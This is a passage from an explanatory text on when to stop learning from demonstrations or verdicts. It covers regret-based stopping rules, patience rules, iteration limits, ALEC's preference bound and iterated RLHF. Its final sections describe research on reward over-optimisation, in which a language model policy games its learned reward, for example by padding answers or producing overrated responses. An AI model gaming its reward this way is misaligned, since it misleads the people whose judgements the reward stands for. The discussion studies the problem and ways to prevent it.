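| 0 | 88 | 95 |
| 0.10 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 0 |

After four demonstrations, the policy is perfect under 88 of the sampled rewards. The 95th result is 0.10, but the 99th is 0.60, so the robot asks for another demonstration. After five, the 99th result is 0.25 and the robot stops. If it had drawn 1,000 samples after the fourth demonstration, with the same proportions, it would have used the 961st result, which is 0.25, and could have stopped one demonstration earlier. More computation can therefore reduce the number of demonstrations a person has to give.

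The 95% confidence applies to each check separately, so over several demonstrations the chance of drawing at least one misleading sample can exceed 5%. Angluin's random checks became stricter with each new hypothesis to prevent this. Here the robot could draw more samples at each check, which would require no extra work from the person.

The robot could also lower the bound by changing its policy. Brown and Niekum gave a robot one demonstration, which showed that red cells were worse than white ones but not by how much. The best policy for the most probable reward treated red as only slightly worse. They then adjusted the policy one state at a time, each time making the change that reduced the bound most. The resulting policy avoided red. Trinh and colleagues' robot always follows the most probable reward, so it may ask for demonstrations that a more cautious policy would make unnecessary.

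### Simulations in four environments

Trinh and colleagues tested the rules in a grid with several kinds of terrain and a driving simulator, which have a limited number of states, and in a lander and a world with lava, which have continuous states. The researchers knew the true reward, so they could check whether the demonstrations really were sufficient when the robot stopped.

The rules were scored by F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of "enough" declarations that are right, and recall is the share of cases with enough demonstrations that the robot recognises. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum. For example, if a robot declares that it has enough demonstrations in ten cases, is right in six of them and misses two other cases where it has enough, its precision is 60%, its recall is 75% and its F1 is 0.67.

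In the grid and the driving simulator, the regret rule had an F1 near 1.00 at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.5. The held-out rule had a lower F1, and the regret rule needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than it did. The patience rule needed slightly fewer demonstrations than the regret rule, with a median difference of 12%, but had a much lower F1. In the continuous environments, the regret rule needed far fewer demonstrations than either alternative, though the held-out rule also had a high F1.

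These results favour the regret rule partly because F1 is based on whether regret is low enough, which is what that rule estimates. F1 also gives no extra weight to stopping too early, although a robot that wrongly believes it is ready can do more harm than one that asks for an unnecessary demonstration. In a separate test with faulty demonstrations, the regret rule stopped too early in less than 5% of cases until about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. Its overall accuracy stayed above 95% until about 30% were. The faulty demonstrations had no clear effect on how many demonstrations the rule required.

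This tolerance depends on how reliable the robot assumes the person to be. Brown and Niekum simulated a demonstrator who acted at random 20% of the time. When the reliability parameter β was above 1 and at most 10, the bound was nearly always at least as high as the true regret. At β = 50, the robot treated the random actions as deliberate and often underestimated its regret. A robot that relied on such an underestimate would stop too early. Trinh and colleagues suggest estimating the person's reliability in a calibration stage before the demonstrations begin.

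### Why a stable policy can be wrong

Suppose a robot has to cross a grid with lava in one corner. In three cells of an open corridor, the person demonstrates moving right, which the robot's policy already does. With p = 3, the patience rule stops there, although none of the demonstrations came near the lava. The posterior still contains rewards under which the robot's planned route is terrible. These rewards are at the top of the sorted list, so the regret rule would keep asking for demonstrations. Trinh and colleagues found that a robot using the regret rule asked for more demonstrations when the ones it received were all redundant or unclear than when they were informative.

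Patience can also stop too late. Suppose two routes around the lava are almost equally good. A new demonstration changes the estimated weight of the lava from −0.50 to −0.51, and the best route switches from the left side to the right. The count goes back to zero, even though both routes have almost no regret under every plausible reward. Trinh and colleagues say this kind of ambiguity is why the patience rule needed so many demonstrations in the continuous environments. Many rewards fit the same demonstrations, so the most probable one keeps changing.

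A similar problem can affect the choice of questions. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier method that selects demonstrations where the person's actions are hardest to predict. Their grid included a "jail" cell that the agent could never leave. Every action there was equally good, so the person's choice stayed unpredictable however much the agent learned. The method therefore selected the jail every time, and the demonstrations provided no useful information.

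Stability has a better record in text classification. *A Method for Stopping Active Learning Based on Stabilizing Predictions* (Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker, 2014) has successive models label the same set of examples and stops requesting new labels when the models agree closely enough. *Analysis of Stopping Active Learning based on Stabilizing Predictions* (2015) reports that this approach consistently reduced the number of labels needed without losing performance in several published tests. It may work better there because it tolerates small changes, requiring 99% agreement beyond chance instead of an identical policy. The learner also picks examples it expects to be informative, so successive labels are less likely to repeat each other. A robot could ignore policy changes that barely affect its expected return. This would prevent some late stops, but not the early stop in the corridor.

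### Eleven people teach the robot

Trinh and colleagues also asked 11 people to teach a simulated robot in the grid and the driving simulator, once with each rule. Participants didn't know which rule was in use. The regret threshold was 0.3, the patience was three demonstrations, and the held-out rule set aside every fifth demonstration. After the robot stopped, participants saw its policy and rated from 1 to 5 how well it matched what they wanted.

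| Rule | States shown, grid | Rating, grid | States shown, driving | Rating, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 22% | 4.31 | 25% | 4.15 |
| Patience | 45% | 3.47 | 69% | 3.00 |
| Held-out | 64% | 4.00 | 60% | 4.00 |

The regret rule needed significantly fewer demonstrations than either alternative in both environments. On a 5 × 5 grid, 22% of the states is five or six, and 45% is about eleven. The differences in ratings were not statistically significant.

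The low ratings for patience are puzzling. The patience and regret rules differ only in when they stop, so patience, with two or three times as many demonstrations, should usually have produced a better policy. With 11 participants, the difference in ratings may be due to chance. Participants who gave more demonstrations may also have become less careful, or expected more from the robot. The ratings are therefore weak evidence that the regret rule produces better policies. The evidence that it saves effort is stronger, but applies only to these settings, since a patience of one or two would also have stopped sooner.

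Patience also did worse relative to the regret rule with human teachers than in the simulations, where it had stopped slightly earlier than the regret rule in these two environments. The regret rule needed over 60% fewer demonstrations from people than from the simulated teacher. Trinh and colleagues think this is because people chose informative states to demonstrate, while the simulated teacher chose states at random. Informative demonstrations lower the regret bound quickly, but they also change the policy more often, and each change restarts the patience count. A patience setting tuned on random demonstrations may therefore work poorly with a good teacher.

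In the grid, 14% of the participants' demonstrations were suboptimal under the reward function the researchers assigned. In the driving simulator, participants wrote their own reward functions and still went against them 8% of the time.

### Bounds that ask for millions of demonstrations

Earlier researchers had calculated how many demonstrations would guarantee low regret. In Trinh and colleagues' grids, a 2004 bound by Abbeel and Ng requires about 65,000 demonstrations for normalised regret of at most 0.5 with 95% confidence, and a later bound by Syed and Schapire requires about 146,000. Lowering the regret threshold to 0.1 raises these numbers to 1.6 million and 3.7 million.

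These methods estimate how often the demonstrator encounters each feature, such as mud or a collision. The estimate has to be precise enough for the robot's policy to be nearly as good as the demonstrator's under any weighting of those features. Halving the permitted regret quadruples the number of demonstrations required. In Brown and Niekum's grids, the Syed and Schapire bound required 23,146 demonstrations to guarantee the same level of regret that Brown and Niekum's method established from one demonstration. Its bound was at least as high as the true regret in 98% of cases.

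Bounds based only on feature frequencies can also mislead when there is little data. Brown and Niekum used a single demonstration of safe driving, with random lane changes, to compare three policies. A simple worst-case bound ranked a policy that tried to hit other cars above a safe one that kept to the right, because the first policy's use of the lanes was closer to the demonstration. The bound based on the posterior ranked all three correctly.

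The posterior makes this saving possible, but it requires assuming a prior over rewards and a value for β, neither of which the older bounds need. The regret rule's confidence is only as reliable as those assumptions.

Bajgar and colleagues prove a limit on the expected number of demonstrations for people whose errors follow the logistic model. As long as no policy has a high enough probability of low regret, a demonstration in at least one state should provide some minimum amount of information. The robot's initial uncertainty is finite, so the process must end. The limit is extremely loose. For a grid with 25 states and four actions and a tolerated failure probability of 5%, it is at least 285 million demonstrations, however much regret the designer permits. In one of their experiments, about 50 demonstrations on a grid with 100 states were enough for the robot to be 90% sure that its regret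 was below 0.1.

Their proof requires the robot to choose where the person demonstrates. Trinh and colleagues tried this with a method from *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), in which the robot asks about the state with the highest regret bound. This reduced the number of demonstrations by about 13% with no loss of accuracy. Bajgar and colleagues criticize the method because high regret from one state may come from a bad decision further along the route. They instead choose the demonstration that should reveal most about which decisions are wrong.

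Setting the number of demonstrations in advance is still common. Bajgar and colleagues' own loop ends when it has used up a fixed budget. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) notes that people training low-cost robot arms have little guidance on how many demonstrations to record. It compares the success of four kinds of policy trained on sets of 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200. It also traces one policy's failures to an idle period at the start of the demonstrations, and removing that period fixed them. If every demonstration shares a fault, that is a reason to edit the data before recording more.

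### From demonstrations to verdicts

In an accept-reject loop, the robot receives verdicts instead of demonstrations. The regret calculation can stay the same because the person's input affects only the posterior. After each verdict, the robot updates its probabilities as in the rug example and then samples rewards as before.

But the number of rounds will be different, because a demonstration that picks one of four actions can provide up to two bits of information, while a yes or no provides at most one. The 22% of states in the user study therefore can't be used to predict how much feedback an accept-reject loop will need. The robot also chooses what to propose, which makes patience riskier, since the robot can get a long run of acceptances by repeating behaviour that the person already likes.

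The regret rule needs a posterior, so it doesn't apply directly to a method such as ICPL. Comparisons between trajectories can provide a posterior even for complex tasks. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) first train a neural network to describe the screen of an Atari game with a few features. They then infer only the weights of those features, which lets a laptop draw 100,000 rewards from the posterior in five minutes. They use these samples to calculate high-confidence lower bounds on a policy's performance. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) also updates a distribution over rewards after each comparison, but its algorithm stops after a fixed number of questions.

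Regret is harder to calculate than performance because the robot has to find the best policy for every sampled reward. Trinh and colleagues' second stopping rule avoids this by having the robot stop when it is confident that its policy improves on an existing one by a chosen percentage. In the simulations, the rule's F1 was between 0.95 and 1.00 for required improvements of 20% to 60%. In an accept-reject loop, the existing policy could be the last accepted one. The rule would then show that the new policy is better, but not that it is close to the best. The percentage also makes sense only if the old policy has a positive value.

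Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the maximum of an unknown function by measuring it at selected points, has a stopping rule with the same structure. The rule in *Regret-Based $(\epsilon,\delta)$-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization* (2026) stops the search when an upper bound on regret, computed only from the measurements already made, falls below a tolerance. Bayesian optimisation measures the function it maximises, whereas a robot never observes the person's reward directly.

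*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) contains the closest test with yes-or-no answers. The agent asks whether the reward for an action in a certain state is at least b, where b is the midpoint of the range still possible. Each answer halves that range. The agent then calculates its worst-case regret over all rewards that fit the answers, without using a posterior, and chooses the policy that minimizes it. It can stop when that worst case is acceptable.

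In simulated problems with ten states and five actions, and so 50 unknown rewards, the agent found a near-optimal policy in fewer than 50 questions. Proving that the policy was near-optimal took more questions, and bringing the worst-case regret to zero took just under 100 on average. By then, the total width of the possible reward ranges was still 68% of its initial value, because the agent asked only about rewards that affected its decision. A strategy that always halved the widest range reduced the total to 16%, but lowered regret more slowly. Regan and Boutilier assumed that every answer was correct. A single wrong answer can invalidate the guarantee, as with the ellipsoid method.

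## Combining an iteration limit with a patience rule or a confidence bound

Regan and Boutilier's agent needed so many questions to bring its worst-case regret to zero that many people would give up before answering them all. Designers therefore often combine a rule that can end the loop early with an iteration limit, which guarantees that the loop ends. The loop stops as soon as either rule applies, so adding a second rule can shorten it but not lengthen it. With some settings, one of the two rules almost never stops the loop.

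### Patience and a limit in a simple model

A simple model illustrates how the two rules interact. It is not a published result, although its formulas are standard. Suppose each proposal has the same probability p of being an improvement that the person accepts, and the person rejects all the others. The loop stops after k rejections in a row or after T rounds, whichever comes first.

The chance that k rejections come before the next improvement is (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.2, this is 0.8³ = 51% for k = 3 and 0.8¹⁴ = 4.4% for k = 14. The count resets to zero after each improvement, so without an iteration limit the loop's chance of reaching five improvements is (1 − 0.8^k)⁵, or about 3% for k = 3 and 80% for k = 14. *Performance Limits of Fault-Tolerant Quantum Error Correction Schemes* (2026) proves the corresponding result with successes and failures swapped, for the number of failures before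 k successes in a row.

The average number of improvements before the patience rule stops the loop is (1 − 0.8^k)/0.8^k, which is about 1 for k = 3 and 22 for k = 14. Dividing by 0.2, the chance of an improvement in each round, gives the average length of the loop, about 5 rounds for k = 3 and 109 for k = 14. The length follows a geometric distribution of order k, a subject that *Recurrence algorithms of waiting time for the success run of length k* (2022) traces back to De Moivre's time.

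| Patience, k | Chance of stopping before the next improvement | Chance of five improvements, no limit | Average rounds, no limit | Loops that a limit of 25 rounds would end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 3% | 5 | 0.02% |
| 8 | 17% | 40% | 25 | 35% |
| 14 | 4.4% | 80% | 109 | 86% |
| 25 | 0.4% | 98% | 1,318 | 100% |

With a patience of k = 3, the limit of 25 rounds hardly matters, because only about one loop in 5,000 gets that far. When k = 14, the limit ends most loops, and it lowers the chance of reaching five improvements from 80% to 57%. The average loop at this setting lasts 24 rounds, so the patience rule saves only one. A patience of 25 or more has no effect, since 25 rejections in a row would take the loop to its limit anyway.

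A designer who wants at most a 5% chance of stopping before the next improvement needs a patience of roughly 3/p, where p is the chance that a proposal succeeds. That means 14 rejections at p = 0.2, 29 at p = 0.1 and 59 at p = 0.05. At p = 0.1, a patience rule this reliable can't stop the loop within 25 rounds.

### What a run of rejections can mean

A patience rule makes sense only because p may have fallen. If p never changed, the fifteenth proposal would be as promising as the first, and a run of rejections would be no reason to stop. Suppose there is an even chance that nothing better remains, and that otherwise p is still 0.2. Three rejections then lower the probability that an improvement remains from 50% to 34%, and 14 rejections lower it to 4%.

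The chance of success usually falls gradually as the hypothesis improves, as it did for the two-setting household robot. With k = 3 and a person who never errs, that robot's chance of stopping before the next improvement would rise from 23% at the start to 41% after five rounds. If p starts at 0.4 and halves after every improvement, a loop with k = 14 almost always finds the first improvement but has an 11% chance of finding five. A designer could compensate by raising k after each success, much as Angluin's learner requires more passed checks for each new hypothesis.

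Wrongful rejections lower p too. If the person rejects 30% of real improvements, p drops from 0.2 to 0.14, and the chance of five improvements with k = 14 drops from 80% to 52%. Small improvements are the easiest to miss. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop in which a language model rewrites a prompt and the system keeps the new version only if it scores higher on a sample of tasks. The paper proves an upper bound on the chance of rejecting a better prompt, and the bound gets weaker as the improvement gets smaller. For example, if the measured difference has a standard error of 10 points, the loop rejects a true gain of 10 points about 16% of the time and a true gain of 2 points about 42% of the time.

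More careful judgements reduce these errors but leave fewer rounds. Liu and colleagues allow 250 test runs in total and try two new prompts per round. This allows 11 rounds if each prompt is tested on 10 tasks, but only four if each is tested on 25. Their loop has no patience rule and ends when the remaining budget can't cover another round. A patience rule that required 14 rejected prompts could stop the 11-round version, which tries 22 prompts, but never the four-round version, which tries eight.

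The model also assumes that every proposal is a fresh attempt, which is often false when a language model writes the proposals. Chen, Chen and Vong (2026), in *Visible but Not Avoided*, had three language models improve an agent that operates phone apps by picking one change at a time from a list of 40. The prompt showed each model which of its recent changes had failed, and in half of the experiments it showed the whole history. Yet 28%, 32% and 63% of the three models' valid proposals repeated a combination the system had already tested, so the outcome was certain to be the same.

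If half of all proposals are repeats and 20% of the new ones succeed, p is only 0.1, and a loop with k = 14 has a 23% chance of stopping before the next improvement, compared with 4.4% without repeats. The designer can avoid this by filtering out repeats or by counting only new proposals towards the patience limit. Clearer wording can also reduce repeats. When Chen and colleagues added a sentence stating that the listed changes were already in use or had been tried and rejected, the share of proposals that repeated a visible rejection fell from 30% to 9%.

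A run of rejections may also occur because the proposer is stuck, even though better options exist. In *Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (2025), a language model suggests ways to make programs run faster and can end the search when it finds no promising change. The model often stopped too early, either after a large gain or after repeated failures, so the system can prompt it to continue. The researchers also restarted the whole search several times. An accept-reject loop could similarly look elsewhere after the first long run of rejections and stop only after the second.

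### Acceptances that restart the count

Mistaken acceptances make the loop run too long. If no better proposal remains but the person mistakenly accepts 10% of proposals, a loop with k = 14 lasts 34 rounds on average instead of 14. At 20%, it lasts 109 rounds on average, as long as a loop in which 20% of proposals are real improvements. A loop that moves to every accepted proposal may also move to worse ones during those rounds.

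Trivial improvements restart the count in the same way, and a minimum gain can prevent this. Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *MAPRO*, use such a rule in a system that improves the prompts of several cooperating language models. After each round t, the system measures the gain ΔS_t, the change in a validation score since the round before. It stops when

max(ΔS_t, ΔS_(t−1), …, ΔS_(t−k+1)) ≤ ε

which means that none of the last k rounds raised the score by more than the tolerance ε. They suggest k = 3 as an example. The score is automatic, such as the share of programming tasks that the system solves, so no person judges the prompts.

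Because the rule compares each round only with the one before, it can end the loop while the score is still rising slowly. With k = 3 and a tolerance of one percentage point, three gains of 0.9 points in a row end the loop, although the score has risen by 2.7 points. The rule can also fail to end the loop when the score fluctuates without improving overall. If the score alternates between 70% and 72%, every second round counts as a gain of two points, and the loop never ends. The score can fall between rounds because the system chooses each round's prompts by a language model's ratings, not by the validation score.

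Measuring gains from the best score so far would fix the second problem. Each restart would then require a score more than a point above the previous best, which can happen fewer than 100 times on a scale from 0 to 100. Zhang and colleagues compare MAPRO with other ways of improving prompts but not with other stopping rules, so their results don't show how well its stopping rule works.

A tolerance can also be relative. *CS-Pi* (2026), a method for generating robot motions that satisfy constraints, repeatedly refines a motion and tracks a measure whose target is 1. It stops when the last five iterations have closed less than 5% of the remaining gap to that target, or after 20 iterations at the latest. On two-dimensional avoidance tasks, this patience rule succeeded as often as the best fixed threshold with 36% fewer evaluations. On a harder shelf task, it saved only 13% of evaluations. The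 fixed thresholds didn't transfer to other tasks. In one narrow scenario, heavy refinement without a stopping rule reduced the success rate from 100% to about zero, which stopping prevented.

The relative rule depends on a known target, which a person's approval doesn't have. In an accept-reject loop, the agent could instead ask the person whether an accepted proposal is clearly or only slightly better, and restart the count only if it is clearly better.

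### ALEC's bound on loss

A patience rule uses only the order of the acceptances and rejections, while a confidence bound also uses the information each answer gives about the options. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) combines such a bound with an iteration limit in a method called ALEC. ALEC helps a person find the best option without comparing every pair, which would take 105 questions for 15 options. Each answer is a ratio, such as "A is three times as good as B".

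1. The person answers n starting questions, which link all the options directly or through others.
2. ALEC estimates a priority for each option and ranks them.
3. It calculates an upper bound on the probability that the leading option's priority is more than 5% below the best one's. If the bound is 10% or less, it stops.
4. It also stops if it has asked 2n questions beyond the starting ones.
5. Otherwise it asks the person to compare the leader with the highest-ranked option not yet compared with it. If none is left, it does the same for the option in second place.

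The leader acts as the current proposal, and each comparison can replace it with a rival. But a ratio contains much more information than a rejection, so the numbers of questions don't apply to a loop with yes-or-no answers.

For each rival j, ALEC calculates the probability that the rival beats the leader by more than the tolerance:

F( −(g_j + δ) / (s × √R_j) )

Here g_j is the logarithm of the leader's estimated advantage over the rival, and s is the estimated typical error in the answers, also on a logarithmic scale. F is the cumulative distribution function of Student's t, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution. The tolerance δ is −ln(1 − 0.05), or about 0.05. R_j measures how indirectly the person has compared the two options. The method treats each comparison as an electrical resistor, so a longer chain of comparisons between the options raises R_j and a second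 chain lowers it.

Calvo Pascual and Mazurek illustrate this with published judgements about how much people consume of seven drinks. They start from six comparisons, with no tolerance and a prior guess of 0.3 for the size of the errors. Water is in the lead, and the formula gives these probabilities:

| Rival | Water's estimated advantage | Comparisons in the chain | Chance that the rival is really ahead |
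|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 2 times | 1 | 7.4% |
| Soda | 2 times | 1 | 7.4% |
| Tea | 4 times | 2 | 4.1% |
| Beer | 4 times | 3 | 5.8% |
| Milk | 4 times | 4 | 7.4% |
| Wine | 12 times | 5 | 3.3% |

Milk is as likely as coffee to be ahead of water, although its estimate is only half as high, because four uncertain answers separate it from water. The rivals' probabilities of being ahead of water add up to 35.3%. This sum is an upper bound on the probability that water is not first, because it counts cases with several rivals ahead of water more than once. ALEC then compares water with tea, which lowers the bound to 14.3%, and water with beer, which lowers it to 4.9%. With a threshold of 10%, it stops after eight of the 21 possible comparisons. Water also comes first when all 21 are used.

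The tolerance matters when two options are nearly tied. Without it, a rival whose estimate equals the leader's adds 50% to the bound, however precise the estimates are, so the questions would continue even though either option would do. With a tolerance, the rival's contribution falls as the estimates become more precise.

A simpler rule would stop once the leader has beaten every rival directly. This is a kind of patience rule that counts the challenges the leader has survived. In simulations, such a leader was also the winner of the full set of comparisons 83–96% of the time. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek derive a condition that guarantees this match, but with 11 or more options at most 0.2% of these leaders satisfied it, so they use the probabilistic bound.

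### Why adaptive questions don't invalidate the bound

ALEC chooses each question in light of earlier answers and checks the bound after every one. This would undermine an ordinary confidence interval, whose guarantee describes how often a fixed procedure would be right. ALEC's bound comes from a posterior, and there the choice of questions cancels out. If u stands for the person's true priorities, the probability of two questions q and their answers a is

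P(q₁, a₁, q₂, a₂ | u) = P(q₁) × P(a₁ | q₁, u) × P(q₂ | q₁, a₁) × P(a₂ | q₂, u)

The two terms for choosing a question don't contain u, so they are the same under every hypothesis about the person and cancel when Bayes' rule divides by the sum over all hypotheses. The term for the decision to stop also cancels if that decision depends only on the questions and answers so far.

The condition can fail if the person influences which questions they answer. Someone who skips a comparison because the two options are very close reveals information about u that the formula leaves out. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek also let the person choose the starting comparisons, which could cause the same problem if people pick the pairs they feel most sure about.

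The bound also depends on the prior and the assumed errors, as the posterior did in the rug example. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek recommend a prior guess of 0.6 for the size of the errors. In the drinks example, this guess would raise the bound after the first six comparisons from 35% to 93%. The two bounds are closer once there are enough answers to estimate the errors from the data.

### How often the limit ended the questioning

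Calvo Pascual and Mazurek tested the recommended settings on 1,000 simulated people in each of six situations.

| Options | Typical error in an answer | Extra questions, with limit | Ended by the bound | Ended by the limit | Loss above 5% when the bound ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 16% | 14.0 of 22 | 68% | 32% | 0.4% |
| 11 | 35% | 16.4 of 22 | 51% | 49% | 1.8% |
| 11 | 65% | 18.2 of 22 | 36% | 64% | 7.6% |
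| 15 | 16% | 20.2 of 30 | 70% | 30% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 35% | 23.7 of 30 | 49% | 51% | 3.5% |
| 15 | 65% | 26.6 of 30 | 28% | 72% | 9.5% |

The bound avoided 11–36% of the extra questions. When it ended the questioning, the loss exceeded the tolerance in at most 9.5% of cases, just under the nominal 10%. The 95% confidence interval for that rate extends to 13.5%, so the true rate may be slightly above 10%. With the more optimistic prior guess of 0.3, the rate rose to 17.1–17.7% in the two situations with the largest errors.

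The saving is less impressive compared with a lower fixed limit. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek also gave ALEC a fixed number of questions at least equal to the average in each row. The version with the bound found the best option significantly more often in only one of the six situations, and never significantly less often. Asking fewer questions therefore gave most of the benefit, although a designer would have to know in advance how many were enough.

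Without an iteration limit, many people would have to compare every pair and still not satisfy the confidence bound. With 15 options and typical errors of 65%, even all 105 comparisons would not bring the bound down to 10% unless the second-best option appeared at least 17% worse than the best. In the simulations, the second-best option was only about 12% worse on average.

These results come from artificial answers whose errors are independent and constant in size. Real people get tired, and their earlier answers can influence later ones. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek name a study with human users as the main next step.

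### Reporting which rule stopped the loop

ALEC returns its recommendation with the final bound and the reason for stopping. Users need the reason because the 10% threshold applies only when the bound ended the questioning, and they can't tell from the recommendation alone whether it did. With 15 options and the largest errors, 23.3% of all simulated people had a loss above the tolerance. The rate was about 29% among those who reached the limit and 9.5% among those whose questioning ended because of the bound. Across the six situations, the rate among those who reached the limit ranged from about 9% to 32%.

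The reason the loop stopped also affects what to do next. If it reached the iteration limit, more questions might help, and the final bound indicates how far the loop was from its confidence target. If the patience rule stopped it, the designer should first check whether the proposals were varied enough.

Over many sessions, the reasons for stopping show whether each rule has any effect. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) studied a loop in which one language model drafts an answer to a question and another criticises it, for at most six rounds. With a rule that waited for the critic's approval, the loop averaged 6.0 rounds, the same as with the limit alone. A patience rule that stopped the loop after two consecutive revisions barely changed the meaning used 38% fewer tokens, with no detectable loss of quality. Only the limit guarantees that this loop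 ends, and Shrivastava withdrew an earlier claim that the drafts must converge.

Two rules can apply in the same round, so the order in which the program checks them affects the reported reason for stopping. In an earlier version of Shrivastava's system, one piece of code stopped the loop and another worked out the reason afterwards. They checked the rules in different orders, so the reported reason could differ from the rule that had stopped the loop. The current version uses the same function for both and checks the iteration limit last, so it reports the limit only if no other rule applied.

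An earlier version is sometimes better than the last one. In Shrivastava's test on 60 questions, the first draft scored 0.700 on average and the sixth 0.670, while the best draft for each question averaged 0.785. None of the practical stopping rules came close to finding the best draft, though a language model did the scoring and the questions had short answers that left little to improve. An accept-reject loop can reduce this problem by keeping every accepted version and asking the person to choose among them at the end, as ICPL does with the winners of its five rounds.

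## Repeated reward modelling for language models

A person can choose among the few versions that an accept-reject loop has kept, but reinforcement learning on a language model may need scores for a hundred thousand responses. Developers therefore collect a smaller set of human judgements and fit a reward model to them, which supplies the scores during training. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) usually has three stages, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026):

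1. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on good example responses. The result is the base model.
2. The base model writes several responses to each prompt, people compare them, and the reward model learns to predict which one people prefer.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model, now called the policy, to earn higher scores from the reward model.

In production, developers usually repeat this process. They collect comparisons of the new policy's responses, update the reward model and train again. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) called this iterated online RLHF. Each round is a large accept-reject step, with thousands of responses as the proposal and the less preferred response in each pair as a negative example.

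The third stage usually maximises

R(x, y) − β × log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where R is the learned reward for response y to prompt x, π is the policy and π₀ is the base model. The second term penalises responses that have become much more likely than they were. Its average without the β is the KL divergence, which measures in nats how far the policy has moved from the base model. At one nat, a typical response is about 2.7 times as likely as before.

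### When the learned reward rises and quality falls

Suppose people mostly preferred the longer of two answers because it was more complete. The reward model may then give credit for length itself. Training first makes the answers more complete and later pads them, so the learned reward keeps rising while people like the answers less, an effect called over-optimisation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that training against a fixed reward model almost always raises the learned reward, but true quality improves only for an initial period and then often declines.

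People can't grade enough responses to trace this decline in detail, so researchers usually replace them with a gold reward model, a much larger model whose scores count as the truth. The gold model labels the comparisons, a smaller proxy reward model learns from them, and the gold model then grades the policy. With this set-up, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that the gain in gold score during reinforcement learning follows

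gain = d × (a − b × log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b depend on the size of the proxy and its training data. The gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and is back to zero at d = e^(a/b). If a/b is 3, quality peaks at about 55 nats, and by about 400 nats the policy is no better than the base model.

A KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance, so it mainly limited how far the policy moved. More preference data helps. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) added the amount of data to the scaling law. The extended law fitted the results with an R² of 97–99%, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion.

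### Restarting or continuing

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used a simulated judge, the gold model, to study what each round should carry over from earlier ones. The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million, and the gold model had 7 billion. Training lasted four rounds, each with 1,000 new comparisons and 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning. They ran almost every variant eight times.

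| Decision in each round | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for the new reward model | The latest, a sample from every round, or all of them | Using all of them worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats |
| Reward to train against | The newest model, the average or lowest score of all models so far, or one model with averaged weights | Little difference with small proxies; with larger ones, the average and lowest scores came close to the best method |
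| Starting policy | The base model, the last policy, or a mixture | The base model was the most robust |

In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the base model. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the base model kept a positive score even at large distances, regardless of how the reward model's data had been combined.

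Using all the comparisons gives the fourth reward model 4,000 examples instead of 1,000, which would help in any case. But a reward model trained on only the latest 1,000 also did much better than the first one, so it matters which policy wrote the responses, because a reward model is more reliable on the kind of text it has seen. In the 2022 study that introduced iterated online RLHF, crowdworkers likewise preferred the policy whose reward model was trained on data that included later rounds, even though both reward models had the same number of comparisons.

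Recovery depended most on the starting policy. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered. Their mean gold scores were no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. Policies that restarted, with comparisons sampled in the same way, improved every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure partly to a loss of variety in the responses. If a policy writes nearly the same response every time, there are few alternatives for reinforcement learning to reinforce.

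The mixture moves the starting point part of the way towards the last trained policy:

new start = (1 − η) × old start + η × last policy

With η = 0 the policy restarts, and with η = 1 it continues. The mixture improved steadily on average, and more with a larger reward model, but it couldn't correct the runs that had over-optimised most.

A restart goes back further than the last accepted state but keeps the human judgements. It takes more computation because every round has to relearn what the last policy could do, and it limits how far the policy can develop. Some developers accept these drawbacks in other kinds of training too. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes a model that operates computers. Each of its supervised training runs starts from the same checkpoint, so improvements carry over through better data, without the accumulated drift of earlier runs.

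Gains diminished after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. The gold model, which stands in for human judges, both labels the comparisons and grades the policy, so a policy that exploited the gold model's weaknesses would look like a success. Human judges also have weaknesses, such as favouring confident answers, and more rounds of the same judgements would not correct them.

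### When retraining reinforces an error

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that repeated rounds can even make matters worse, because the policy writes the data for the next reward model. They show that a policy that took this into account would maximise

r(x, y) + g · I(x, y)

Here r is the current learned reward. I(x, y) is the change in the reward model's parameters if response y were given slightly more weight in its training, and g is the direction of parameter change that would raise the policy's average reward. The second term is negative for a response that scores well now but would lead the retrained model to give lower rewards. Ordinary RLHF ignores this term, so the policy learns to produce overrated responses, and retraining on them can reinforce the error.

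Small experiments suggest that the collapse is most likely when the reward model is too simple to represent true quality. Adding an approximation of the missing term as a penalty prevented the collapse in simulations and improved the responses of a language model with one billion parameters. The theory assumes that the reward model's training has a single best solution, which is generally not true of neural networks. The collapse is also not inevitable. Wolf and colleagues' proxies were far smaller than their judge, but they improved over the rounds even when trained only on the latest policy's responses.

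### Stopping at over-optimisation and asking again

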